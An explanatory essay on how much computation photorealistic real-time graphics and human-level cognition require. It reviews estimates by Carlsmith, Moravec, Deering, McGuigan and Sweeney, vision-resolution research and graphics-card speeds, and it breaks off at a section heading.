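# How much computation do photorealistic real-time rendering and human-level cognition need?

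## What do the estimates measure?

Photorealistic real-time rendering means computing images that a viewer cannot tell from a real scene, fast enough to respond to whatever the viewer does next. Human-level cognition, as forecasters of computing use the phrase, means doing the mental work that a person can do. People have estimated how fast a computer would have to be for each, expressing each estimate as a single number of arithmetic operations per second. The estimates disagree, and those for the brain differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Some of the disagreement is about eyes and neurons, and some arises because people use the same name for different measurements.

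### The units

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Carlsmith's review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), counts one FLOP for each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures speed. A trillion FLOP/s is one TFLOPS, and a thousand TFLOPS is one PFLOPS, or 1e15 FLOP/s. The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

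Older estimates use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction may be an addition, but it may also fetch a number from memory or jump to another part of the program, and on some processors a single instruction performs many additions at once. So there is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg complained that a MIPS figure also depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design. Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist whose paper was under discussion, replied that he took his figures from standard test suites, which usually agreed to better than a factor of two. That is a fair defence for comparisons between computers, but Sandberg was worried about comparing very different systems, and a brain is very different from a workstation. He did not press the point because estimates of the brain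 are good to an order of magnitude at best, so a factor of two hardly matters.

### Rated speed and delivered speed

A chip's rated peak is the speed it would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time. In practice they never are, often because they are waiting for data from memory or another processor. McGuigan's *Graphics Turing Test* (2006) therefore gives two figures for photorealistic interactive images, 1,036.8 TFLOPS peak and 518.4 TFLOPS sustained, assuming a well-written program could use half the machine's capacity. The usable share can be much lower. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot program onto a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS from his desktop workstation.

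The gap between rated and achieved speed has not closed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of training an AI model, reports that each chip sustained 21% of its rated 2,250 TFLOPS, or about 470 TFLOPS, and averaged 18% including the slow warm-up after restarts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests aiming for more than 40%. Running a finished model can be far less efficient than training one. In the tests of *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026), one audio model used 0.096% of an Nvidia H100 chip's peak with ordinary software. Software that handled many requests together raised this to 9.95% on the same hardware, a hundredfold increase in useful speed.

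Even the efficiency percentage depends on how the calculations are counted. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run measured at 26% by the software and 34% by hardware counters. The chips did some calculations twice to avoid storing the results, and the software's formula left out the repeats.

A chip's rated peak also depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. A 16-bit number has fewer significant digits than a 32-bit or 64-bit one, and a chip can generally do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so one chip has several rated peaks. The 2,250 TFLOPS above is a 16-bit rating. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) therefore measures the fraction of peak that a program uses against the peak for that program's precision. Carlsmith's definition of a FLOP does not fix the number of digits, so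 anyone who compares a brain estimate with a chip's rating has to choose a precision, and that choice can easily change the result by a factor of several.

FLOP/s leaves out other limits on a computer's performance, such as memory and communication. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the simulated connections, and so had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's figures assume that memory and communication are good enough to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. They are budgets for the FLOP/s that an idealized machine delivers, and he warns against using them to infer which actual computers would be sufficient.

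### The parts of the brain

The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells specialized for sending and receiving signals. A neuron signals with a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre to the neuron's synapses, the connections through which it influences other neurons. There the spike can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, which is 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

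Three regions matter for what follows. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes how the retina, a thin layer of neural tissue in the eye, does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain along about a million fibres. The cortex, the brain's folded outer part, makes up about 80% of its mass and includes the visual cortex, which receives those signals. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, is important for controlling movement. It has only about a tenth of the brain's mass but some 50 billion very small neurons, around half of the total, and most of them have few synapses. A region's share of the brain can therefore differ a good deal depending on whether it is measured by mass or by number of neurons.

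### The two targets

"Photorealistic" can mean that a picture could pass for a photograph, and Tom's Guide's *The Tech Challenges to Photorealistic Games* starts from roughly that definition. McGuigan's test is stricter. A person views a real or computed scene and acts on it, for instance by steering a robotic arm or driving a vehicle whose windows may be screens. The computer passes if the person can do no better than guess whether the scene is real. McGuigan allowed the person an eye patch, since depth seen with two eyes is hard to simulate.

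Most of the computation is needed to produce images fast enough for interaction. McGuigan started from images of the Parthenon that an audience of graphics professionals had found essentially indistinguishable from reality. Each took two hours to compute on one processor. An interactive display needs a new image every thirtieth of a second, which is 216,000 times faster, so he needed 216,000 processors. According to American Scientist's summary of Jensen and Akenine-Möller (2010), *The Race for Real-Time Photorealism*, an average frame of the Pixar film *Ratatouille* took about 23,000 seconds to compute, and video-game players want that quality at 60 frames a second, which is about 1.4 million times faster.

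For cognition, Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task the human brain can do. He treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour, and reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a review of average quality within a week. The standard is a generic human brain, so the estimate doesn't have to cover one machine that is the best in the world at everything. He leaves out whether the machine would be conscious and any work the body does.

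McGuigan pointed out that the two estimates have different starting points, which affects how much to trust them. In 2006, programs could already render photorealistic images slowly, so one could time such a program and multiply by the speedup needed for real time. No program could think as well as a person, even slowly, so estimates for cognition had to start from the brain.

### Enough, minimum and equivalent

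An estimate that a brain corresponds to 1e15 FLOP/s could mean that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, that nothing less would be enough, or that the brain is in some sense a 1e15 FLOP/s machine. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the others.

Carlsmith explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists, and you count 100,000 bricks in it. You now know that 100,000 is enough, but not how far below that the minimum might be, because you have studied one bridge and not the theory of how few bricks a bridge can need. If the existing bridge were steel instead, you could still try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. But the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer unless you specify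 the purpose.

Brain-based figures estimate how much computation one existing design uses. They can support the claim that a budget is enough, given the right software, as in Carlsmith's conclusion that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not sufficient. Such a claim is easier to establish than a minimum, because one adequate design proves it, while a minimum has to hold for every possible design. Paul Christiano, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought the brain's usage might be close to the minimum for some tasks, because he expected it to do at least a few things nearly as efficiently as possible, using most of its resources. If he is right, brain-based figures are also some evidence about the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

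Carlsmith found that people mean several things by a computer's equivalence to the brain. Some mean the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. Others require the computer to work in a brain-like way, and the estimate can change enormously depending on how brain-like it has to be. Others consider only programs that people could realistically find, and some draw looser analogies between brains and computers.

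Authors can easily mix up the minimum computation a task needs with the amount a particular program uses. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, labels his chart of animals and machines with the power of "the smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior", which describes a minimum. But he got the brain's place on it, about 100 million MIPS, by comparing the retina with the vision programs of the day and scaling up, so a more efficient vision program would have lowered the figure. McGuigan similarly defines his scale as the computing power necessary to pass the test, then derives it from one particular renderer.

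### Running cost and training cost

Most current AI systems get their abilities through training, in which a program processes many examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output is good. Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate the finished system, and training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. Since one is a rate and the other an amount, a statement such as "human-level AI needs 1e15" is incomplete without a unit.

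*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) estimates that for each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter in use when it runs and 6 when it trains, plus a smaller term that grows with the length of the text. Running takes one forward pass through the network, with a multiplication and an addition per parameter. Training adds a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

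A factor of three is small, but training repeats the step a huge number of times. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A computer that delivers 1e11 FLOP/s could label ten pictures a second with it but would need about three years to train it. Similarly, hardware fast enough to run a mind might be far too slow to train one.

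### Reading a date off a graph

Forecasters estimated the brain's computing power so that they could predict when computers would match it. For decades, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys had grown roughly exponentially, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters could extend that line to the brain's estimated power and read off the year. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used this method to predict that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s.

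A large error in the estimate of the computation needed changes the predicted date only a little, which helps to explain why people were content with rough estimates. The wait is the number of doublings still to come multiplied by the time each takes. In a toy model that Moravec wrote for his critics, an ordinary computer starts at 100 MIPS, human performance needs 1e8 MIPS, and power per dollar doubles every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings, so the date is year 20. If he had set the target a thousand times too low, the true date would be only ten years later. An error in the growth rate matters more, because it changes the time that every doubling takes. Grace (2015) noted that by 2009 Moravec was writing of another 20 or 30 years to close the gap, apparently because he thought the fall in costs had slowed, though she knew of no evidence that it had.

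Martin (2009), in *Epic*, reported the view of Tim Sweeney, of the games company Epic, that real-time graphics were "only about a factor of a thousand off" and would close that gap in 10 to 15 years as "just a result of Moore's Law", the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so he was assuming one every 12 to 18 months.

The basic objection is that a fast computer does nothing interesting without the right software. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were already sufficient and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The economist Robin Hanson challenged Moravec's evidence that AI improves in step with hardware, which came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting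 recognition. Hanson pointed out that many researchers had long avoided these fields because they knew speed was the limit there. They had chosen problems where they thought the shortage was knowledge, and Moravec's graph did not show that faster machines would supply it.

Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". This partly conceded Hanson's point, since that knowledge has to be acquired somehow. When pressed, Moravec agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received vast computing power overnight, but he held that under 1998 conditions computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

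Carlsmith says that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so part of the software problem can now be measured in FLOP. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was using estimates of the brain's computation as one input to an estimate of how much computation training would need. Neither her estimate nor a count of neurons shows which abilities a given amount of training will produce.

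## How much computation would fill human vision with photorealistic images?

Human eyes have limited sharpness, field of view and ability to follow fast changes. Beyond those limits, a more detailed picture looks no better. One can therefore estimate the computation needed by multiplying the number of pixels a perfect display would have, the number of times per second a computer must redraw them, and the work each pixel takes. Michael Deering of Sun Microsystems and Tim Sweeney of Epic both made estimates based on these limits.

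### Deering's model of the eye

In *The Limits of Human Vision*, Deering worked out the smallest useful pixel from the finest stripes people can see. The optics of the pupil, the spacing of the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina, and tests on people all give a limit of about one pair of dark and light stripes per minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree). Drawing a pair takes two pixels, so the smallest useful pixel is about half a minute of arc wide. Deering used 28 seconds of arc, which is 129 pixels per degree.

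People can do better than this on some tests, such as noticing that a large object has shifted by three seconds of arc. Deering argued that the visual system works out such shifts by combining many coarser samples, and that it can do the same with a properly smoothed picture made of 28-arcsecond pixels.

Vision is this sharp only at the centre of gaze. Deering kept the full density of pixels within 1 degree of the centre, then cut it to a half, a quarter and an eighth in successive rings, and to a sixteenth beyond 12 degrees. He called these factors of resolution, but they give his total only if they apply to pixels per unit of area, which makes a pixel in the outermost ring four times as wide as one in the centre. If they applied to pixels per unit of length, it would be sixteen times as wide, and the total would be about 1.1 million pixels per eye.

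His factors give a total of 14.83 million per eye, compared with 226 million if the eye were equally sharp everywhere. About 92% of the 14.83 million lie more than 12 degrees from the centre, because that region is so large. The total therefore depends heavily on how well people see out of the corner of the eye.

Graphics programs usually build surfaces out of small triangles, so Deering converted pixels into triangles:

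60 frames per second × 2 eyes × 14.83 million pixels × 6 surfaces × 1 triangle per pixel = 10.68 billion triangles per second

The 6 is what graphics programmers call depth complexity, the average number of surfaces a program draws for each visible pixel. If a tree stands in front of a house and the house in front of a hill, a program may draw the hill and the house before covering them with the tree. In Deering's experience, programs that discarded hidden objects early could usually keep the average between 3 and 6. His figure of one triangle per pixel was also an empirical estimate. He described the result as a conservative average, neither a minimum nor a maximum, and warned that changing any assumption could alter it greatly.

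### Why tracking the gaze saves so much

The 14.83 million pixels are enough only if the computer tracks where the person is looking and keeps the sharp region there. If a person stands inside a spherical screen and can turn to face any part of it, a computer that doesn't track their gaze has to draw the whole sphere at full sharpness, which takes 682 million pixels per eye. Tracking cuts this by a factor of three because one eye sees only a third of the sphere at a time, and by another factor of fifteen because most of what it sees is blurry. Together these reduce the triangle rate about 45-fold, from 491 billion a second to 10.68 billion.

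Other counts that assume uniform sharpness are similarly large. *Sensor and Display Human Factors Based Design Constraints* gives about 14,400 × 24,000 pixels, or 346 million, for the entire field of human vision. Reality Labs, Meta's headset division, puts the width of the field at about 13,000 pixels for 20/20 vision, with each pixel about twice as wide as in the paper's count.

Tracking also requires a new image to arrive before the person notices the old one is wrong. In *Creating the Perfect Illusion*, Cuervo, Chintalapudi and Kotaru (2018) expected that a headset with truly lifelike images would need a separate machine to render them. They doubted that the wireless and compression technology of the time could handle the amount of data or deliver it quickly enough.

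An ordinary screen needs much less computation because it fills so little of the view. A widescreen film covers about a twentieth of one eye's field, and a normal television less than a hundredth. Deering calculated that most such displays need under half a billion triangles a second, a twentieth of what it takes to surround the viewer. Estimates of the computation needed for "photorealistic graphics" can therefore differ by a factor of twenty, depending on whether they refer to a screen or to everything a person sees.

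### Sweeney's 5,000 TFLOPS

In February 2012, Sweeney estimated that a "good enough" approximation of visual reality would take 5,000 TFLOPS (Kotaku, 2012). He was speaking at DICE, a conference for game developers, in a talk titled "Technology and Gaming in the Next 20 Years" (Game Informer, *Epic's Tim Sweeney*, 2012). He compared the eye to a 30-megapixel camera and said that people cannot perceive frame rates above 72 a second (GameSpot, *Tim Sweeney's Crystal Ball*, 2012). He thought 2560 × 1600 pixels would be enough for a screen that fills 30 degrees of the view, and 8000 × 4000 for one that fills 90 degrees (PC Perspective, 2012). He also estimated that the geometry would require 40 billion triangles a second.

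An 8000 × 4000 screen has 32 million pixels, close to Deering's 29.7 million for both eyes together. The totals agree partly by luck, because Sweeney's smaller field of view happens to make up for the lack of gaze tracking. His screen shows a single image that covers 90 degrees and is equally sharp all over, while Deering gave each eye its own image, about 169 degrees wide with coarse edges. Sweeney also allows more triangles, about 17 per pixel in each frame against Deering's six.

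Several ratios in press reports of the talk don't match the underlying figures. PC Perspective says the fastest graphics chip of the day could draw 2.8 billion triangles a second and was a factor of 50 short of the goal, but the goal of 40 billion is about 14 times that rate. De Maesschalck (2012), in *Sweeney*, compares 5,000 TFLOPS with a graphics card rated at 3.5 TFLOPS and calls the gap "almost 150 times", when it is about 1,400 times. Kotaku's factor of 2,000 over "today's hardware" is correct if it refers to the hardware that ran Samaritan, a 2011 demonstration of Epic's graphics software that needed 2.5 TFLOPS. A date predicted from the smaller ratios would have been several years too early.

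### Do the limits of the eye hold up?

In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured the finest detail people can see, in pixels per degree of visual angle. They slid a monitor towards or away from the viewer on a motorised track to change the pixels per degree smoothly, without resampling the image and altering its detail. Eighteen people, mostly students or lab members, viewed two intervals and said which one contained fine stripes. At the centre of gaze, the average limit for black-and-white stripes was 94 pixels per degree, and individual limits reached 120. Tests with black and white text gave similar results.

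The experiment's average of 94 pixels per degree is higher than the 60 that display makers often assume, which corresponds to 20/20 vision, but lower than Deering's 129. Replacing Deering's figure with 94 would cut his pixel count nearly in half, because the count grows with the square of the pixels per degree. Sweeney's screen works out to 89 pixels per degree, which is slightly too coarse for the average person in the experiment. Raising it to 120 would multiply his pixel count by 1.8.

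An older experiment comes closer to testing photorealism. Masaoka and others (2013) compared pictures of various resolutions with real objects and collected scores for how real they looked, according to Ashraf and colleagues. The scores began to level off somewhere between 106 and 156 pixels per degree, a range that includes Deering's figure. Masaoka estimated the limit at about 120, though Ashraf and colleagues note that he did not directly measure a threshold there.

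*Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola* tested 16 participants with the blur from their eyes' own optics removed. Their thresholds for telling which way a letter E was facing ranged from 20.6 to 28.5 seconds of arc. Deering's 28 seconds is near the weakest participant's threshold, and nobody has this optical correction in everyday life, so it looks like a safe choice for natural vision.

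Ashraf and colleagues found that sharpness fell by a factor of 2.3 at 10 degrees from the centre of vision, and that the median person could see 22 pixels per degree at 20 degrees. The density of useful pixels per unit area therefore falls about fivefold at 10 degrees and eighteenfold at 20, fairly close to Deering's factors of 8 and 16. But Deering kept the density at a sixteenth all the way to the edge of vision, while the sharpness of real eyes keeps falling. If the measured decline continued to the edge, about 4 million pixels per eye would be enough instead of 15 million. That is a long extrapolation, since the experiment stopped at 20 degrees. People also differ a lot. At 20 degrees, the sharpest 5% of the sample could see at least 35 pixels per degree, which requires 2.5 times as many pixels as the median.

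Colour vision declines faster. Resolution for red-green and yellow-violet patterns had fallen almost fivefold by 10 degrees. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that headsets could therefore draw less colour detail towards the edges.

The evidence for the frame rates is much weaker. Deering wrote that very little was known about how people see complex images that change rapidly, and he chose 60 frames a second hoping that would be enough. He mentioned speculation that rates above 300 might look more natural, because the eye would then blur moving objects by itself. At 60 frames a second, which might be too low, an object that crosses the view at 60 degrees a second jumps a whole degree between frames, or 94 pixels at the average limit of sharpness. A program can blur the object across the gap, but the right amount of blur depends on whether the person's eyes are following it.

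Sweeney's figure of 72 frames a second may have come from old monitors. In a comment under PC Perspective's report, a reader who had written about frame rates in 1999 recalled using 72 because CRT monitors hardly flickered at that rate. He now thought this was a mistake, because flicker is a separate problem from smooth motion. He also said some research had found that more than 240 frames a second felt more real than 120, but he named no study, so his comment is weak evidence that 72 is too low. At 300 frames a second, Sweeney's estimate would rise about fourfold, to 21,000 TFLOPS, if each frame took the same amount of computation.

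### The cost of shading a pixel

Sweeney's screen has 32 million pixels and redraws them 72 times a second, or 2.3 billion pixels a second. At 5,000 TFLOPS, that allows about 2.2 million FLOP for each pixel in each frame. Most of that goes to shading, which is working out the colour and brightness of whatever is visible at the pixel. The program has to calculate which lights reach the surface, how the material reflects them, and how much light arrives after bouncing off other things, and measurements of the eye don't determine how much arithmetic that takes.

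Tom's Hardware's *Epic's "Samaritan" UE3 Demo Required 2.5 terraFLOPS* (2012) reports that the demonstration ran at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 30 frames a second, so 2.5 TFLOPS comes to about 40,000 FLOP per pixel. (The same article mentions "48 operations per pixel", which would need only 0.003 TFLOPS.) The 2,000-fold increase from Samaritan to Sweeney's "good enough" budget is therefore a factor of 37 for more pixels and frames, multiplied by a factor of 54 for more work on each pixel. We can check the factor of 37 against vision research, but the factor of 54 is Sweeney's judgement of how much better the lighting had to get.

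His experience gave him some basis for the estimate. In Animation World Network's interview *Epic Games Founder Tim Sweeney Talks Tech*, he said that Doom had needed about 10 million FLOP/s in 1993 and Unreal a billion in 1998. About 99% of the graphics in console games of the day used what he called a second-order approximation of how light travels through a scene, and Samaritan was just reaching the third order. But knowing how much computation each earlier step needed isn't enough to work out how many steps remain before people can no longer see the difference. De Maesschalck noted that the 5,000 TFLOPS covered only visual effects that programmers already understood how to model. In 2016, according to TweakTown, Sweeney suggested that about 40 TFLOPS, 125 times less, might be enough for photorealistic surroundings without people.

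Multiplying the number of pixels by a fixed amount of computation per pixel is a reasonable way to estimate the total. In *Toward the Graphics Turing Scale on a Blue Gene Supercomputer*, McGuigan (2008) rendered a model of a large molecule by ray tracing, which follows the paths of light backwards from the viewer into the scene. The rendering included soft shadows, calculated by sending out many random rays. On a single processor, rendering sixteen times as many pixels took 15.6 times as long.

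The same experiment shows how much the computing capacity needed per pixel depends on the machine. The large version of McGuigan's picture used about 0.94 million FLOP of rated capacity per pixel with 64 processors and 2.6 million with 6,144, probably because the processors spent more of their time communicating. Tracing the picture took 2.64 seconds on the larger machine, so 30 frames a second would have needed about 1,400 TFLOPS even with no further loss of efficiency. Loading the scene and writing out the image took another 13.7 seconds, which faster arithmetic would not have shortened.

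Film rendering used even more computation. Pharr (2005), in *The Quiet Revolution In Interactive Rendering*, estimated how much from a published account of a frame that took 4 hours and 9 minutes to render. The program did 13.7 million shading calculations for 216,000 pixels, or 63 per pixel. Pharr guessed that each calculation took 100,000 shading instructions, that each of those took four processor instructions, and that shading was 90% of the work. This gives about 6 trillion operations for the frame, or 28 million per pixel. Graphics chips of the time could do about 4,000 operations per pixel in games. Pharr wondered whether even 40,000 would produce better images, and thought the 30 million or so used in film would probably never be necessary.

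The table applies these computation figures to Deering's case of two eyes with gaze tracking. Every row uses the same number of pixels and 60 frames a second.

| Rendering | FLOP per pixel per frame | TFLOPS for both eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Games in 2005 (Pharr) | 4,000 | 7 |
| Samaritan (Tom's Hardware) | 40,000 | 70 |
| Molecule, 64 processors (McGuigan) | 0.94 million | 1,700 |
| Sweeney's "good enough" (Kotaku) | 2.2 million | 3,900 |
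| Molecule, 6,144 processors (McGuigan) | 2.6 million | 4,600 |
| Film frame in 2005 (Pharr) | 28 million | 49,000 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, since McGuigan's figures include time when the processors were idle, while Pharr's are guesses at the operations the processors carried out. But even without the 2005 games, which are clearly not photorealistic, the computation per pixel varies by a factor of 700. By comparison, for a display that tracks the gaze, the uncertainty is a factor of about four for sharpness and about five for frame rate.

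### Estimates that start from existing pictures

We can avoid choosing a figure for computation per pixel by timing a program that already makes convincing images, as McGuigan did in 2006 with the Parthenon pictures. His 216,000 processors had a combined rating of 1,037 TFLOPS, which he halved to get his figure for sustained performance.

The halving is a little odd, because 216,000 processors are enough only if dividing the work among them wastes no capacity. If half the capacity is wasted, the job needs 432,000 processors, rated at about 2,070 TFLOPS in total, and McGuigan went on to recommend a machine with 400,000. Yet he also thought that IBM's BlueGene/L, rated at 367 TFLOPS, would seem to have enough power. His estimate is best taken as roughly 1,000 TFLOPS, for one image rather than two. He gave no resolution for the Parthenon pictures, so we can't tell how well they would fill a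 person's view.

However, he had a good reason for preferring this method to Deering's. He argued that counting triangles can mislead when most of the computation goes into shading or simulating the physics of the scene. Whether viewers can tell the picture from reality depends on the shading and physics as well as the triangles.

Film studios also make many convincing images. Pixar made *Ratatouille*, which is a cartoon and not photorealistic, with about 850 computers and nearly 3,200 processors, according to American Scientist. Multiplying the speed of one such processor by 1.4 million, the speedup needed for 60 frames a second, would not establish how much arithmetic is necessary, because the speedup only measures time.

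Pharr had examined a similar gap between film and games, a factor of about a million. He estimated that processors rendering film frames did useful work only 3.3% of the time, mostly because they were waiting for data, which accounts for a factor of 30. The speed of graphics chips, about ten times that of ordinary processors, accounts for another factor of 10. He attributed the remaining factor of 1,000 to 3,000 partly to better pictures in film and partly to more efficient methods in games. For instance, Epic's programmers could reduce a character from 2 million polygons to 5,287 triangles and keep most of its visible detail.

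Film studios also have little reason to make frames render faster. Coding Horror's *Real-Time Raytracing* explains that Pixar's artists want almost unlimited detail, and that the company let them use more computers for longer as its resources grew. The time per frame therefore depends a good deal on what a studio can afford.

The oldest estimate comes from Whitted, who developed an influential method of ray tracing at Bell Labs in the late 1970s. An executive asked him over lunch what running it in real time would take. In what he later wrote was a joke, Whitted suggested an array of Cray supercomputers, one for each pixel, with red, green and blue light bulbs on top.

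The figure of 49 TFLOPS for this array comes not from Whitted but from dahart, a Hacker News commenter who multiplied 160 million FLOP/s per Cray by 640 × 480 pixels. Whitted did display his pictures at that resolution in *An Improved Illumination Model for Shaded Display*. But his VAX, which was much slower than a Cray, already calculated a pixel of a simple scene in a sixtieth of a second, so one VAX per pixel would have been enough to render that scene at 60 frames a second.

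One Cray for each of Sweeney's 32 million pixels would come to 5,120 TFLOPS, almost exactly Sweeney's total. The match is a coincidence. Whitted's pictures showed shiny spheres and a checkerboard, and his paper left out the light that matt surfaces receive from nearby objects because the computation would have been "overwhelming".

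## How have the rendering estimates fared?

Tim Sweeney estimated the computation needed for realistic graphics in 2009, 2012 and 2016. Each estimate was for a different kind of picture, which is why his figures look inconsistent. Graphics cards have since become fast enough to test some of the estimates.

### Three estimates for three kinds of picture

In May 2009, Sweeney forecast that games would close a thousandfold gap in 10 to 15 years, or by 2024 at the latest. His full answer, in *Epic's Sweeney* (Edwards, 2009), shows that he meant lighting that bounces realistically between surfaces, edges without jagged steps, and static scenes and motion as good as a film's. He thought these needed only "brute force computing power", and he excluded anything that requires simulating human behaviour.

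He didn't say what to multiply by a thousand. Elsewhere in the interview he said that a pair of high-end graphics cards had about ten times the graphics power of a games console. One console of the time, the Xbox 360, could do 0.25 TFLOPS according to Kotaku's *Unreal's Next Engine Will Need a Console At Least Ten Times More* (2012). Multiplying by a thousand gives 250 TFLOPS for the console or about 2,500 TFLOPS for the pair of cards. If he had the cards in mind, his 2009 and 2012 estimates differ only by a factor of two.

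Game Informer reported that Sweeney expected consoles to need a few more generations to reach the 5,000 TFLOPS he estimated in 2012. The estimate covered how skin looks but not how people move, speak and think.

In July 2016 he suggested a much lower number, "maybe forty Teraflops", for moving scenes with wet or reflective surfaces but no people, as Alessio Palumbo of Wccftech reported. He told GameSpot that graphics cards could already draw photorealistic scenes without people if neither the objects nor the lights moved. Such scenes are easier because a program can work out in advance how the light bounces around and store the result, but when things move, it has to redo much of that work for every frame.

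Some of the 125-fold drop from 2012 comes from leaving out people, and some may come from drawing fewer pixels per second. Sweeney's 2012 estimate was for 2.3 billion pixels a second, but the reports of the 2016 interview mention no resolution or frame rate. If he was thinking of 1920 × 1080 pixels at 30 frames a second, as in the Samaritan demonstration, the lower pixel rate accounts for a factor of 37, and the work per pixel falls only 3.4-fold. At 3840 × 2160 and 60 frames a second, the pixel rate would account for less than a factor of five, and the work per pixel would fall 27-fold. So we can't tell how far he had changed his mind about how much computation realistic lighting needs.

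### What graphics cards can do

Graphics cards now have two kinds of arithmetic unit, with very different rated speeds. The general-purpose units, which run the shading programs, can do almost any calculation on 32-bit numbers. The matrix units only multiply and add grids of numbers, usually at lower precision, and are mainly used to run neural networks. The table gives peak rated speeds. The figures for the last three cards come from Nvidia's description of its RTX Blackwell chip design.

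| Card | Year | General arithmetic, TFLOPS | Fastest matrix arithmetic, TFLOPS | General arithmetic as share of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon HD 7970 | 2012 | 3.5 | none | 0.07% |
| GTX 1080 | 2016 | 9 | none | 0.2% |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 35.6 | 142 (16-bit) | 0.7% |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 82.6 | 661 (8-bit) | 1.7% |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 104.8 | 1,676 (4-bit) | 2.1% |

In *Photo-realistic graphics could take 40TFLOPS, according to Epic's Tim Sweeney*, Martindale guessed that a pair of cards might be enough within a few generations. The RTX 3090 came close to 40 TFLOPS, and after three generations a single RTX 4090 reached double that figure.

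Sweeney has since been impressed by graphics that needed even less computation. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Tim Sweeney*, he says a 2024 demonstration of a game set in snowy wartime France used about 20 TFLOPS of graphics performance. It included a burning trash can, and he says this was the first time he had seen a demonstration where that kind of smoke no longer looked like a video game. He gives most of the credit to the artists and says a novice using the same software would have made something much worse.

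But he doesn't think 40 TFLOPS was enough. In ACM SIGGRAPH's *Do We Have Enough Shaders?* (2024), he said that graphics "could easily consume another 10×" in shading speed without running out of improvements. Ten times the RTX 4090 is 826 TFLOPS. He was now describing high resolution, high frame rates, and geometry and lighting as precise as the eye can see, which is closer to his 2012 target. The 2016 figure looks about right for some carefully made scenes, but too low to cover everything a game might show.

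The 2009 forecast failed, at least by Sweeney's account. Its 15 years ended in 2024, and he was then asking for at least ten times more computing power. If "graphics power" meant arithmetic, the hardware hadn't improved a thousandfold either. The RTX 4090, still Nvidia's fastest consumer card in 2024, had about 330 times the rated speed of the Xbox 360 and 33 times that of the two high-end cards.

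General arithmetic speed grew 30-fold from the Radeon of 2012 to the RTX 5090 of early 2025, doubling every 2.7 years on average. His 2009 forecast required a doubling every 12 to 18 months. The RTX 5090 would still have to be 48 times faster to reach 5,000 TFLOPS. At the average rate since 2012, a consumer card would reach that speed around 2040.

That date is probably optimistic, because progress has slowed. The RTX 5090 has 27% more general arithmetic than the RTX 4090 but uses 28% more power, so arithmetic per watt did not improve. Both generations use the same manufacturing process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*. The article reports a leaker's claim that the next generation won't arrive before 2028. Nvidia declined to comment on the claim. The price of an RTX 5090 rose above $9,000. The article suggests that Nvidia is prioritising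 chips for data centres, which earn it more money.

Memory speed has also improved less than arithmetic speed. Between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090, general arithmetic nearly tripled in speed, but the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory less than doubled. A program that spends much of its time waiting for data will therefore have gained less than one would expect from the table.

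The matrix units bring Sweeney's target of 5,000 TFLOPS closer only if neural networks can take over part of the rendering, as they do in current games. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations a second on its *GeForce RTX 5090* page, two-thirds of Sweeney's figure. But that rating is for 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen different values, too few for the geometry in a program that traces light through a scene. It is also double the 1,676 in the table because it assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications in a network where the right numbers are zero.

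### Tracing one pixel in sixteen

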